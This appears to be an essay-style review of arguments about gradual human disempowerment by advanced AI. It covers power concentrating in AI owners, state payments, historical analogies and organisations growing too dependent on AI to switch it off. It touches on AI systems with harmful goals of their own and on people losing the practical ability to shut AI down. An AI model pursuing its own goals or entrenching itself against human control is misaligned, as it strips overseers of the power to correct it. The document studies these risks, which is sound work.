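*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes in reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that most people could lose power but that some would probably keep it. Wages might disappear, but the income from AI would go to its owners, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep control, and AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. According to the notes, extreme concentration of power is therefore a more likely result, unless the AI systems have harmful goals of their own.

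*The benevolence of the butcher* imagines 10,000 people who own all the advanced AI and robots, and who could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. The title alludes to Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. The essay argues that payments to everyone from a tax on the owners would depend on benevolence. This overlooks that governments can force the owners to pay, and that citizens can vote for governments that will. But citizens would have less power to resist if a government stopped the payments or the elections. Someone who lives entirely on state payments may have nothing else to fall back on, whereas a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage.

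Defenders of the idea of gradual disempowerment also doubt that formal power is enough. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. Critics of this comparison answer that kings didn't lose their power gradually, without anyone noticing. Charles I was beheaded, and later kings gave up power partly because they remembered his fate. If people lost power in a similar way, they would probably notice and fight back.

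In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, and thinks the greatest upheavals may come before advanced AI arrives, because people expect it. The criticism is reasonable, and early resistance would be well timed, because people have the most bargaining power while their work is still needed. But he doesn't show that the opposition would win, and some people would be organising in support of AI.

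People could also try to keep themselves useful. *The benevolence of the butcher* considers allowing AI to think but not to control robots, so that people would still have to produce the food, minerals and steel and would keep their power to strike. The essay argues that a society unable to stop itself from building AGI probably wouldn't stop AI from controlling robots either, and a country that did might fall behind others that didn't.

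People will also come to depend on AI, which could weaken their position before machines have fully replaced them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system but have no workable alternative to it. For example, a hospital that had used AI for ten years to schedule its operations might have nobody left who could do the job. The hospital could reduce this danger by keeping trained schedulers and practising the switch back to them. But that means paying people for work the AI normally does, and a hospital short of money would be tempted to cut those jobs first.
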